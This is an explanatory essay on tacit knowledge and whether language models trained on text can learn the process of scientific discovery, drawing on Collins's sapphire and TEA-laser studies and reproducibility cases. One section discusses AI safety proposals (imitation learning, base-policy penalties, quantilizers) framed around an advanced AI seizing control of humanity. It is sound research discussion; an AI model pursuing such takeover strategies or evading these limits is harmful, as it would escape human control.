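# Tacit knowledge and unwritten reasoning missing from models trained on text

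## What a model trained on text is said to lack

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not stated in words, and in some cases cannot. A chemist may know that a reagent works well only when it comes from one supplier, or see at a glance that a measured curve has the wrong shape, and may not mention either in a paper. Explicit knowledge is what people have set down in words, symbols or diagrams that others can use. Scientific papers contain mostly explicit knowledge. They report what a group found and give a tidied account of how, but leave out most of the manual skill, guesses and failed attempts that came first.

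A student can learn what the texts leave out by working beside someone who knows it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn first from text, so they may not learn the missing part at all. Some researchers think the models don't, because they can repeat and recombine published results but have no access to the process that produced them. Whether this view is right matters for how far AI can do science on its own and for some proposals for making AI safe.

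### How a model learns from text

A model's corpus is the text it is trained on. Most companies disclose little about theirs, but the Allen Institute for AI has described the corpus for its open model, Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a first stage of training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 76% of them from web pages and 14% from academic PDFs.

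Training has the model predict the next token at every position in that text. The model receives the words so far and gives a probability to every token that might follow. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model given the phrase "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller amounts to thousands of other tokens. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "participants", the penalty is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. If the model had given it 16%, the penalty would have been about 1.8. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty. The penalty depends only on the words, not on whether a sentence is true or how its author came to write it.

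A model trained only to predict text is a base model. It completes text, so if a user types "Explain photosynthesis in simple terms", it may well continue with a second exam question. It has learned a human-like prior, which is a probability distribution over outputs acquired by predicting what people produce. After "We purified the product by", for instance, it assigns most of the probability to the few methods that chemists usually report and very little to a method that no chemist has described.

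Developers usually train the model further. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same exercise on instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning then trains the model by trial and reward, without needing human examples of how to succeed. Many models also learn to write a reasoning trace, a chain of steps that comes before the answer. These stages can overlap. Ettinger and colleagues put reasoning traces into a middle stage of base-model training, so even their base model was trained on more worked reasoning than ordinary web pages would have provided.

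### The argument in premises

The case against learning discovery from text can be set out like this:

1. Discoveries depend on skill, judgement and failed attempts that nobody wrote down.
2. A corpus holds only what somebody wrote down.
3. A model that predicts a corpus acquires only what the corpus states.

So a model that learns from a corpus imitates the results of discovery and not the process.

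The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Even if the other two premises are true, the conclusion could be false if a model can infer what a text leaves unstated from what it states. People can do this in simple cases, such as working out how to multiply after seeing only the answers to enough multiplication sums. In premise 1, "depend on" might mean that nobody could make the discovery without the unwritten part, or only that people have made discoveries with its help. In the second, weaker sense, a machine might reach the same results another way, and the conclusion would matter much less.

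In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing favours conclusions over process, positive results over negative ones, and ideas that fit the prevailing theory over ideas that challenge it. A model trained on the literature inherits this selection, and in their view more text of the same sort cannot restore what was left out.

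Their running example is the search for solid-state electrolytes, solid materials that could carry the ions in a new generation of batteries. The literature reports recipes and conductivity figures, but not which recipes for garnet-type materials keep producing unwanted secondary phases, which conductivity figures reflect the shape of the sample more than the material, or which families of candidates several groups have tried and quietly dropped.

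Bisht and colleagues cite two experiments to show the importance of failures. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on records that included unpublished failed syntheses, and it beat experienced chemists at picking conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds. In 2025 Ding and Li tested language models on simulated discovery tasks, where the models extended known results but consistently missed the anomalies that should have made them drop a hypothesis. These experiments don't fully support Bisht and colleagues' conclusion that a corpus filtered for success cannot teach a model when to abandon an idea. The 2016 result shows that records of failure contain usable information, but not that a model needs them to learn this. The 2025 result fits the argument, but a model could miss anomalies for other reasons, such as how its developers trained it after pretraining.

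Critics also worry that a model that has learned a field's usual opinions as its prior will tend to give low probability to findings that contradict them. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Critics suggest that a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation. That may be true, but Shechtman's colleagues were hostile to the finding for years, so the case does not distinguish models from people very well.

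Bisht and colleagues accept that AI systems already work as collaborators, and they do not claim that an autonomous AI scientist is impossible. They also make an exception for fields where results can be checked quickly, such as mathematics, and do not dispute claims that AI can make discoveries there on its own. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, either accepts a result or returns a detailed error within seconds. In materials science, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a stand-in for stability, while an attempt at synthesis can take months and produce a result that itself needs interpreting.

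This concession matters for the whole argument because mathematicians also leave their failed attempts out of print. If AI succeeds in mathematics anyway, one explanation is that a system with a fast checker can make its own failures and learn from them. A gap in the corpus would then do lasting harm only where checking is slow. Georgescu and Narayanamurti, in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, an essay that otherwise reaches similar conclusions, also single out mathematics, where language models have solved several of the problems compiled by Paul Erdős. But they attribute part of the success to documentation, because mathematics is among the most formalised and best recorded of the sciences. If they are right, the mathematical corpus has smaller gaps, and premise 3 survives. The first explanation is a reason for the natural sciences to pursue faster experiments and better simulators,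 while the second is a reason to keep better records.

### Three ways of being missing

Discussions of the gap often use "tacit" for everything that is absent from print. That runs together several absences with quite different remedies.

Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Bisht and colleagues, following the philosopher Michael Polanyi, argue that an experienced researcher can recognise a result that looks too clean without being able to say fully why. Eliezer Yudkowsky extends this idea to human thinking in general in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky writes that words "only trace our real thoughts" and that what lies beneath them cannot go into any dataset. Yudkowsky therefore considers imitating human words a hard and probably impossible way to train a powerful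 system. Yudkowsky allows an exception for a system strong enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", but would no longer call that imitation. The exception amounts to giving up premise 3 for sufficiently capable models.

Much more knowledge could be written down but has not been. Georgescu and Narayanamurti give as examples the reason for a design choice and the assumptions behind the cleaning of raw data. They see no barrier in principle to recording such things, but they point out that know-how gives a laboratory an advantage over its rivals, which is a reason not to share it. Most of the electrolyte examples belong here too. Bisht and colleagues present them as knowledge that is hard to put into words, yet each can be stated in a clause. For example, a laboratory could publish the fact that a particular recipe reliably produces the wrong phase.

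Models also lack knowledge that people wrote down but that isn't in the training data, such as the contents of laboratory notebooks, internal reports and equipment logs. Nobody knows how much of this material exists. Even formal publications are only partly available. Georgescu and Narayanamurti estimate that about 35% of the roughly 170 million publications indexed by the database Dimensions are open access, and that the available share rises to a bit under 50% when they add publishers with public deals with AI companies. They don't count paywalled papers that circulate online in other copies. Even when knowledge is in the training data, it may be too rare to have much effect on the model, as with a trick that appears in one forum post among trillions of words.

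Opening archives would let models train on private writing, but it would not supply knowledge that cannot be put into words. A machine would have to get that knowledge by practice or observation, if it can get it at all.

### What would test each premise

Testing premise 1 requires comparing someone who has only the written record with someone who has more. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) makes this comparison for research software. It defines tacit knowledge as the decisions that a paper alone does not settle but that can be recovered from code for related papers, the errors and logs that appear when the program runs, and conventions visible only across a community's many implementations. If a reproduction fails with the paper alone and succeeds with these additions, the paper lacked necessary information and the experimenter can identify what supplied it. Because the definition counts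 only recoverable knowledge, such experiments cannot detect knowledge that is impossible to put into words. To test the value of information about failed attempts, Georgescu and Narayanamurti propose training one model on what worked in a field and another on both what worked and what did not, then giving both the same benchmark. If the second model did no better, that would be evidence against the part of premise 1 that concerns failures.

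Premise 2 looks true by definition, but the argument needs the stronger claim that the corpora developers actually use contain little of the process of discovery. Testing that claim requires counting. Critics tend to argue from the published literature, yet about three quarters of Olmo 3's first-stage corpus is web pages, and Barolo lists code repositories among the usual sources. People complain about failed experiments in forum threads and describe dead ends in bug reports. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3's training data in full, so anyone could begin to find out how much of this material there is, and in which sciences.

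To test premise 3, a researcher has to deliberately leave something out of the corpus, train the model, and see whether it produces the missing thing anyway. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, come close to this in materials science and in regulatory genomics, the study of how DNA controls gene activity. They varied the share of monofacts, facts that occur exactly once in the training set. This idea comes from the statistics of missing probability mass, where a larger number of items seen once is a standard sign that more remains unseen. More monofacts led to more discoveries in two families of models, and the diversity of the training set did not explain the effect. The effect weakened when the models were miscalibrated, meaning that their probabilities did not match how often they were right.

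Taken literally, premise 3 rules out discoveries of this sort, so the result is evidence against it. The result is weaker evidence against the conclusion, because a missing fact about a material resembles the recorded facts around it, whereas knowing which experiment to run next, or when to stop, may not resemble anything in the corpus.

*Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) proposes a test closer to that kind of knowledge, in which AI agents reproduce astronomy papers from start to finish. A single paper often reports a choice without giving the reason. The hope is that failures and parameter conflicts that recur across hundreds of reproductions would reveal the reasons. Many texts would then jointly imply what none of them states, but the work is so far a research plan and reports no new discoveries.

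### Why AI safety researchers care

Some proposals limit the risk from advanced AI by keeping a system close to a human-like prior. The rationale is that an AI pursuing a goal as hard as it can may find strategies that no person would use and no designer foresaw, while human behaviour stays within a familiar range. Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply this to extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating very badly and would be easy to distinguish from a human. Cohen and Hutter reason that an advanced imitator will probably imitate well.

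Developers already use a looser form of the idea. When they apply reinforcement learning to a language model, they commonly add a penalty for moving away from a "base policy", the model that only predicts text. The penalty discourages actions that the base policy makes very unlikely. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, observe that this gives up the best available strategies along with the catastrophic ones. They also warn that the constraint can fail for an advanced system when the base policy is a learned approximation of trusted people.

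The quantilizer is a closely related proposal, due to Jessica Taylor. It samples at random from the best fraction q of a trusted distribution instead of taking the best option of all. The trusted distribution might, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests, weight each action by how likely a human is to perform it. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, gives the definition explicitly. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and rank the actions by a score U that says how well each serves the stated goal. Go down from the top of the ranking until the actions passed account for a fraction q of the total probability, and call the action at that point the cut-off. The quantilizer then chooses action a with probability

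- Q(a) = D(a)/q, if a ranks above the cut-off;
- Q(a) = whatever probability is left over, if a is the cut-off action;
- Q(a) = 0, if a ranks below it.

When q = 1, this imitates D exactly. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches choosing the highest-scoring action that has nonzero probability under D. In every case Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under D, the trusted distribution.

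The safety comes from that inequality, because it holds for disastrous actions that people almost never take. It holds equally for the steps that lead to a discovery. If a human-like prior gives those steps no probability, no value of q will produce them. If it gives them very little, only a small q will make them likely, and a small q also weakens the limit on everything else.

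## Kinds of tacit knowledge and what language can pass on

Whether a human-like prior gives any probability to the steps behind a discovery depends partly on what kind of knowledge those steps use and how much of that knowledge language can pass on.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he argued that scientists rely on skills and commitments they cannot fully spell out, and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". The usual example is that most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say which features they went by. Polanyi thought this was because we rely on the features without attending to them, and not only because we lack the words. Similarly, a pianist plays without attending to her fingers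 and is likely to stumble if she starts to. He also held that nobody could have wholly explicit knowledge, because understanding the words that express it is itself tacit.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had already distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, most famously in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued against the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule and then applying it. A person can consult a rule well or badly. If consulting it well required consulting a second rule, that would require a third, and so on, and the person would never act. So some know-how cannot come from consulting rules. Ryle's argument leaves open whether someone could write down rules that describe this know-how, which is the question that matters for a text corpus.

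Know-how and tacit knowledge overlap but are not the same. Anyone who can do long division can write out the steps, so that know-how is explicit. A nurse's conviction that a patient is getting worse may be tacit, even though it concerns a fact.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied physicists since the early 1970s, gives a working definition of tacit knowledge in laboratories. It is knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not passed on, or cannot pass on, in formulae, diagrams, descriptions or instructions. This definition is easy to apply, because a researcher can look for an experimenter who fails with the documents and succeeds after a visit. But it also covers secrets and details that a journal had no room for, because a visitor picks those up too. Strictly, neither should count as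 tacit, since a group that keeps its recipe in a locked notebook, for example, is withholding explicit knowledge.

One way to distinguish tacit knowledge from knowledge that was only withheld or left out is to imagine that the knower is willing to talk, has unlimited space and is asked the right question. If the knower could give a full and usable answer at once, the knowledge was only withheld or left out. It was tacit if nobody would have thought to ask the question, or if the answer would not help.

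Collins lists five types of knowledge that a visit can pass on:

- Concealed knowledge is what an experimenter keeps back, or what a journal has no space for.
- Mismatched salience arises when two groups attend to different variables, so that one does not think to mention what the other does not think to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge requires someone to point, demonstrate or let the learner feel.
- Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that matters although the experimenter doesn't realise it. A visitor may copy it without noticing either.
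- Uncognised knowledge, which may also be uncognisable, covers things people do without knowing how, such as forming acceptable sentences in their native language.

### The sapphire measurements

Collins applied these types to a measurement of the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. Q indicates how slowly a struck object stops ringing. For an object vibrating at frequency f,

Q = πfτ,

where τ is the time the vibration takes to fall to about 37% of its starting amplitude. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had been reporting values up to 4 × 10⁸ for about twenty years. The crystals vibrated some 40,000 times a second, so this Q corresponds to a τ of about 53 minutes. Until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had exceeded about 5 × 10⁷, which corresponds to less than seven minutes.

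Physicists cared because they were planning new mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers to measure tiny changes in distance. A mirror with a high Q rings in a narrow band of frequencies, so less of its own vibration mixes with the signal.

The experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread or wire, clamps the ends above it and pumps out the air. An oscillating electric field makes the crystal vibrate. The experimenter then switches off the field and uses a laser to track the vibration as it dies away. Energy can leak into the clamp, the remaining air and the places where the thread rubs on the sapphire, and also into the thread if the pendulum's frequencies match the crystal's. Almost every mistake therefore lowers the measured Q.

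Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the Russian result during some of those twenty years. When they got low readings, they could not tell whether their technique was poor, their crystals were worse or the Russian figures were wrong. The Moscow group let people think it might have special crystals developed for military use. Few Western physicists knew Russian science well enough to judge.

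In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow experimenter whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Nobody got a high Q on either visit. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and in three weeks the Glasgow group tried twenty suspensions on it without getting a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found this crystal was not as good as he had said. They still believed him, because they had watched him work and seen his predictions come true. He returned in 1999 with another crystal, and in mid-June, after a week of long days, the group measured a Q above 10⁸. One of its members later repeated the measurement at Stanford, on American sapphire and with no Russian present.

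The table sorts what Glasgow learned by Collins's types and adds the cheapest likely remedy for each.

| What the Glasgow group learned | Collins's type | What might have supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the two and a half hours of pumping in trial runs, and save the best vacuum for the end | Concealed knowledge or mismatched salience | One sentence |
| Hang the crystal on as short a thread as possible | Concealed knowledge or mismatched salience | One sentence, or a diagram marked as true to scale |
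| Use fine Chinese silk instead of steel piano wire | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised knowledge | A sentence, and a parcel of thread |
| Keep adjusting the clamp by tiny amounts | Ostensive knowledge | Video, or a printed count of the runs needed |
| Leave the right film of grease on the crystal | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised knowledge | Text for the need, practice for the amount |

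The grease is the most instructive item. Checkhov sometimes hung the crystal on a thick larded thread, which left a thin ring of fat, and then rehung it on fine silk. At other times he drew the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group tried the ear method and found that only some people had the right kind of skin. The Moscow group had already written, in a book published in English in 1985, that a fatty film such as pork fat was important. Glasgow had used a commercial grease anyway, and learned from the visit how much the fatty film mattered.

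### What could supply each type

Text can supply concealed knowledge once somebody agrees to write it down. Mismatched salience is harder to fix in writing, because an experiment has indefinitely many variables and the author doesn't know which ones a reader will get wrong. A longer paper helps only if it happens to mention those variables. Video works better because a camera records things that nobody chose to mention, and conversation works better still if the learner can describe a failure and get a diagnosis.

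Language may be able to convey some ostensive knowledge. Collins writes that there is no vocabulary for exact amounts of pork fat or for the degree of care a clamp needs, but that may reflect what people have bothered to measure. A laboratory could weigh the fat. For care, Collins himself proposes that papers report how many months and runs a result first took, and how many it takes now. A reader who knows that success usually needs seven runs has learned a good part of what the Glasgow researchers called patience, but would still have to learn the feel of the thread through practice.

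No author can deliberately write down unrecognised knowledge. It may get into a corpus by accident if many laboratories record their materials and somebody compares the laboratories that succeed with those that fail. Video might also record it. Acquiring uncognised knowledge seems to take long practice among people who already have it, and more instructions would not replace that practice. But Collins found no uncognised knowledge passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the broad language of science. The case therefore offers little support for the view that laboratory skill is mostly beyond words.

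It also has no control. Checkhov brought silk and a better crystal as well as skill. An Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999 using tungsten wire, and an American group reached high Qs in glass by an entirely different method. The people who made the Moscow measurement used unwritten knowledge, but others may have been able to reach similar results without that particular knowledge.

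### Bicycles and manners

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins replaced the five types with three, which most real skills combine. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* describes relational tacit knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason", because people are keeping secrets or do not realise what a learner needs to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals share in it by living there. Collins thinks that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can foresee how to do this for collective knowledge.

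Riding a bicycle was Polanyi's example. A rider who starts to fall steers towards the fall, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright. For speed v, gravity g and an angle of lean θ, the curve that balances the lean has radius

r = v²/(g tan θ).

A cyclist travelling at 5 metres a second and leaning five degrees must steer a curve with a radius of about 29 metres to stay balanced. The formula for that radius is explicit but almost useless to learners, who would fall before they finished the calculation. Video helps them a little, but they learn mostly through practice. Collins argues that the obstacle lies in human bodies, because a rider on the Moon could follow the formula as an instruction if the bicycle fell slowly enough. A fast controller can do so on Earth. A machine that has the equations, sensors and a handlebar to turn can therefore acquire somatic knowledge that a human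 cannot acquire by reading.

In a passage quoted by the economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010), Collins distinguishes the somatic knowledge needed to balance on a bicycle from the collective knowledge needed to ride it in traffic. A rider in traffic has to know what a driver's glance means in a given town and when people there ignore the rule about giving way.

Conversational manners are almost entirely collective tacit knowledge. People learn how long to wait before speaking, and whether "how are you?" calls for an answer. An etiquette manual can state rules, but applying them takes judgement, and any rules for that judgement would also take judgement to apply, which is Ryle's regress again. Video can show timing and posture, practice lets a person see someone look hurt or disappointed, and membership of the group keeps them up to date as manners change. But a corpus also contains millions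 of letters, novels and forum arguments in which people are polite or rude, and a model that learns from these doesn't need a manual. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that language models are brilliant at writing fluent prose, which is a collective skill.

This nearly reverses Collins's order of difficulty. He ranks the kinds by how hard it would be to state them as rules, and collective knowledge is the hardest. For a learner that works from examples, the written part of collective knowledge may be the easiest to get, because people use that knowledge when they write. Details such as pork fat and patience may be harder to learn because few people wrote about them.

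### Talking physics without doing it

If people can pick up collective knowledge through language, language alone may also take them some way into a specialist field. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, Collins spent more time with gravitational-wave physicists than with any other group, including sociologists. He could not do their calculations or build their apparatus, but he could argue with them about physics. He called this interactional expertise, a command of a specialist field's language gained by talking with its experts without doing the work. Contributory expertise, by contrast, is the ability to do the field's work and add to it.

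Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, base the idea on separating language from practice. A community needs both, since there would be no language of tennis if nobody played, but they argue that an individual can acquire the understanding from talk alone. In their example, a lion cub that could converse and was raised among people would learn to talk about chairs even though its legs were wrong for sitting. Their strong interactional hypothesis claims that someone who learned only through talk could in principle become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They did not really believe this, so they tested whether blind people could pass as sighted to find where the hypothesis broke down, and were surprised to find no limit there.

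Collins also tested himself. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) recounts the first trial, in which he and a physicist each answered seven technical questions by email and nine other physicists tried to tell them apart. Seven could not, and two picked Collins as the physicist. In 2015 he took a harder version with eight new questions, and four gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers out of 32. Three specialists averaged 27, Collins got 25, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the specialists' department averaged 19, and two social scientists who knew his work averaged 17.

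This is good evidence that a person can talk at a specialist's level without practising, although it comes from one unusual man and a handful of questions. Most of the questions required explanations, and a slip in the sapphire paper suggests what such questions could fail to detect. Collins writes there that ringing times can be of the order of tens of years, but the formula gives less than an hour. His figure is roughly what one gets by mistaking a Q of 4 × 10⁸ for a number of seconds.

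The tests also don't separate the effects of talking from those of reading, because Collins did both, though he credits the talking. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009) outlines a ladder of expertises that places primary source knowledge, which is gained from a field's papers alone, above popular understanding and below interactional expertise.

The rank is low because readers can seldom tell from the literature which papers specialists take seriously. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had founded the search for gravitational waves, published an apparently sensational result. His earlier detections had lost credibility about twenty years before, and when Collins asked around the field, he found nobody else who had read the new paper. In *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge*, Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo (2017) ran Weber's paper through the automatic filter of a physics preprint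 server. The filter had flagged 88% of the physics submissions that human moderators rejected in one year, but it passed Weber's paper as normal. The same ignorance can do great harm outside physics. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki urged South African legislators to read the online literature on the dangers of AZT, a drug for HIV. Specialists no longer took those papers seriously, and Collins and colleagues repeat an estimate of 10,000 avoidable deaths.

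### Where a language model falls

A model trained on text has, by this ranking, primary source knowledge on an enormous scale. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) adds that new scientific knowledge forms in conversations within closed groups, while models draw on writing. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) offers some supporting evidence. Two physicists gave GPT-5.1 between 6 and 10 out of 10 for its answers to textbook questions, such as whether gravitational waves exist. A panel of models did much worse when asked to write up the detection of a 10-solar-mass neutron star spiralling into a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Only one or two noticed that no neutron star can be so heavy, and none noticed that so large a system would produce a signal too low in frequency for the detector to register.

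But a careful reader could find both faults using published physics, so these failures need not come from a lack of conversation. The request also presented the detection as a fact, and no physicists answered it for comparison.

Collins's own results provide a better argument against his ranking. In the 2015 test, he was sure that the physicists had wrongly answered a question he had right, about the benefits of building a detector underground. He thought the main disturbance was the changing gravitational pull of air moved by wind, as specialists had believed a decade earlier. They had since concluded that the pull of ripples in the ground mattered more. Collins quotes a 2011 review article that states the newer view, so someone who had only kept up with the reading could have answered the question better than he did.

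He replies that one short conversation can fix a technical gap like this, and that the serious loss was that he knew fewer of the people involved. Of 45 physicists who emailed about a possible detection in 2015, he roughly knew 20, but a few years earlier he might have known 40. He could not tell how seriously to take a message if he didn't know the sender. Much of this knowledge of people never reaches a public corpus, but some eventually does. For example, Weber's loss of credibility is now described at length in print because Collins wrote books about it.

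Speech and writing also overlap. Collins and Thorne count emails as a continuation of conversation once the writers know each other, and two of Collins's later books relied heavily on reading physicists' emails. He seems to value access to informal, current talk, some of which a corpus could contain. He and Evans also define their strongest hypothesis by performance in a language test, so it seems inconsistent to mark a model down for how it learned if it passes the same test.

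*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises an argument by Budding (2025) that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense proposed by the philosopher Martin Davies. Roughly, this requires internal states that carry meaning, have structure and act as common causes of related outputs. Davies denied that neural networks qualify. If Budding is right, a model can know things it never states, but it might still lack what a particular group of physicists knows.

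### A reader who has never entered a laboratory

Collins imagines a newborn who can read and is given the whole internet. He argues that the newborn would form no stable picture of the world, because nobody has taught it what to trust. A contrasting hypothetical is a woman with an ordinary upbringing who, by early 1998, has read everything ever written about measuring Q but has never entered a laboratory.

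She would probably do well in an imitation game. She would doubt Weber's paper because she has read reports of failed attempts to repeat his earlier detections. She would do worse at judging a paper by an author whom insiders distrust for reasons they never published. If asked to plan the sapphire measurement, she would specify pork fat because she has read the Russian book, but she would not know how much to use.

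If somebody then gave her a crystal, some thread and a vacuum chamber, her first readings would be poor. But since mistakes nearly always lower Q, she could treat each higher reading as progress, and vary the grease, the thread and the clamp until she had worked out much of what Checkhov knew. A language model without instruments is in the position she was in before she had the equipment.

Her greatest difficulty might be deciding whether to go on. The Glasgow group kept trying through months of failure because they had met Checkhov and trusted him. She would have only the published figure, so she couldn't tell whether twenty bad suspensions meant that she had made a mistake or that the Russians had. A line in the original paper about how many runs failed before the first success would have helped her decide.

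## Laboratory skill that written methods leave out

In the early 1970s, physicists in several British laboratories had articles about a new kind of laser and most of the parts to build one. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how they learned to make it work.

### Copying a laser

The laser gets its energy from an electric discharge through carbon dioxide. Gas at higher pressure can give a more powerful beam, but above a small fraction of atmospheric pressure the discharge usually collapses into an arc, a narrow spark that leaves most of the gas unexcited. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, announced a laser that avoided arcs at full atmospheric pressure. The current ran across the tube instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable, and it came in pulses too short for an arc to form. Physicists called the design the transversely excited atmospheric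 pressure laser, or TEA laser. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories, two in government and five in university departments, had built TEA lasers or were trying to. Collins found them by asking each group who else was working on the problem. He then sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found no others.

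Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. Apart from Origin, every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser. Collins mapped twelve of these transfers. In four, somebody spent a long period at the source laboratory, for example on a fellowship or student placement. The others relied on visits and telephone calls, often several rounds, because the first attempt after a visit tended to fail.

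Nearly all the links came from earlier dealings or acquaintance, and only one began with a letter to strangers. A government defence laboratory that Collins calls Grimbledon was at the centre of the British network, and one university department got access through a former colleague and co-author there. The only Scottish group learned from Americans who had trained in the same research group as its own members.

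Two people described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. A language model that has read everything about an apparatus resembles that go-between. But a go-between would fail anyway if his particulars were incomplete, and those in circulation often were. A member of Origin said that authors publish enough to prove they have done something but never enough to let anyone else do it. Some laboratories answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Part of what was missing was therefore explicit knowledge that people held back and could have published. By the time Collins wrote, a much fuller article had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American group was trying to build a laser from it, and had begun by telephoning its authors to check that the tolerances were right.

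Secrecy is only part of the explanation, because even the people with working lasers did not fully understand them. One developer had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked. A British group outside the seven built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run and gave up.

In another case the written information was more exact than it needed to be. A source laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British group, not knowing that a rough shape would do, found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British group filed theirs roughly to shape using templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that co-operation between the British groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

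The study is good evidence that laboratories copied the laser through contact, but it does not show that building one required contact. Origin's physicists had no working laser to visit and succeeded by trial and error, after people had assured them in print and in person that the principle could not work. Collins allows that someone could reinvent the device without even reading the literature.

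### The length of a lead

As Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), people who worked from articles ended up with something that looked like a laser but produced no beam. One reason, now well understood, is that the lead between the top electrode and the large, heavy capacitor that supplies the pulse was too long. A circuit diagram shows this connection as a line whose length means nothing, so a builder with only the diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the electrode. A builder who had visited a working laboratory would have seen a complicated metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and would have copied it.

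The lead matters because of its inductance, which is its opposition to changes in current and which grows with its length. If a capacitor of capacitance C discharges through an inductance L with little resistance, the current peaks after a time

t = (π/2)√(LC).

Quadrupling the inductance therefore doubles the time. The laser works only if the pulse ends before an arc can form, so it won't work if the lead is too long.

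Anyone can now read this, including a model whose corpus contains the interview. The knowledge was tacit in the 1970s because the people who had it did not realise that it needed saying, and it became explicit when somebody worked out what the visitors were copying. Collins (2001) lists this as one of four ways in which a difficult procedure becomes routine, with things that were not obvious becoming obvious as scientists deal with one another. This can take time. Collins's 1974 paper mentions that an experienced physicist at Origin spotted the importance of a transformer's inductance in another group's laser, but it does not mention the lead. A model trained on text should therefore do better with techniques that scientists have discussed for years than with new ones, where nobody yet knows which details matter.

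### Details nobody thought to mention

Similar omissions occur in biology. Two laboratories working on breast tissue kept getting different results, although they assumed they were following the same protocol. Hines and colleagues published the case in 2014, and the National Academy of Sciences' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* retells it. When the researchers finally did the experiment side by side, they found that one laboratory stirred the cells gently and the other shook them vigorously. One word in the protocol could have specified the method, but both methods are common, so neither laboratory had thought to mention which it used, and nobody had known that the mixing could affect this experiment.

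Finding such differences can be slow. In 2013 three researchers set out to learn why laboratories disagreed about compounds that were supposed to lengthen the lives of worms. According to the National Academy of Sciences, worms lived a full day longer if technicians handled them gently. One laboratory also counted a worm's age from when the egg was laid, and another from when it hatched. Aligning the protocols took more than a year. The researchers could then see that some of the remaining variation came from the worms themselves, because some cohorts followed a short-lived pattern of aging and others a long-lived one. The differences in technique had hidden this previously unknown variation.

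Penn State's *Variations between labs can misinform scientific AI models, team reports* (2026) describes four American laboratories that tested the same rhodium-based catalyst for turning carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, a first step towards making fuel. They agreed on the protocols in advance because they wanted data for training AI models, but they still produced different amounts of carbon monoxide and of methane, an unwanted by-product. The teams found a handful of causes, and one of the biggest was how hard each laboratory shook or stirred the mixture. The results became more consistent after the laboratories standardised further. Olena's *Potential Causes of Irreproducibility Revealed* reports a similar disagreement among five groups that tested cancer drugs on cultured cells, even though they shared protocols, reagents and cell lines.

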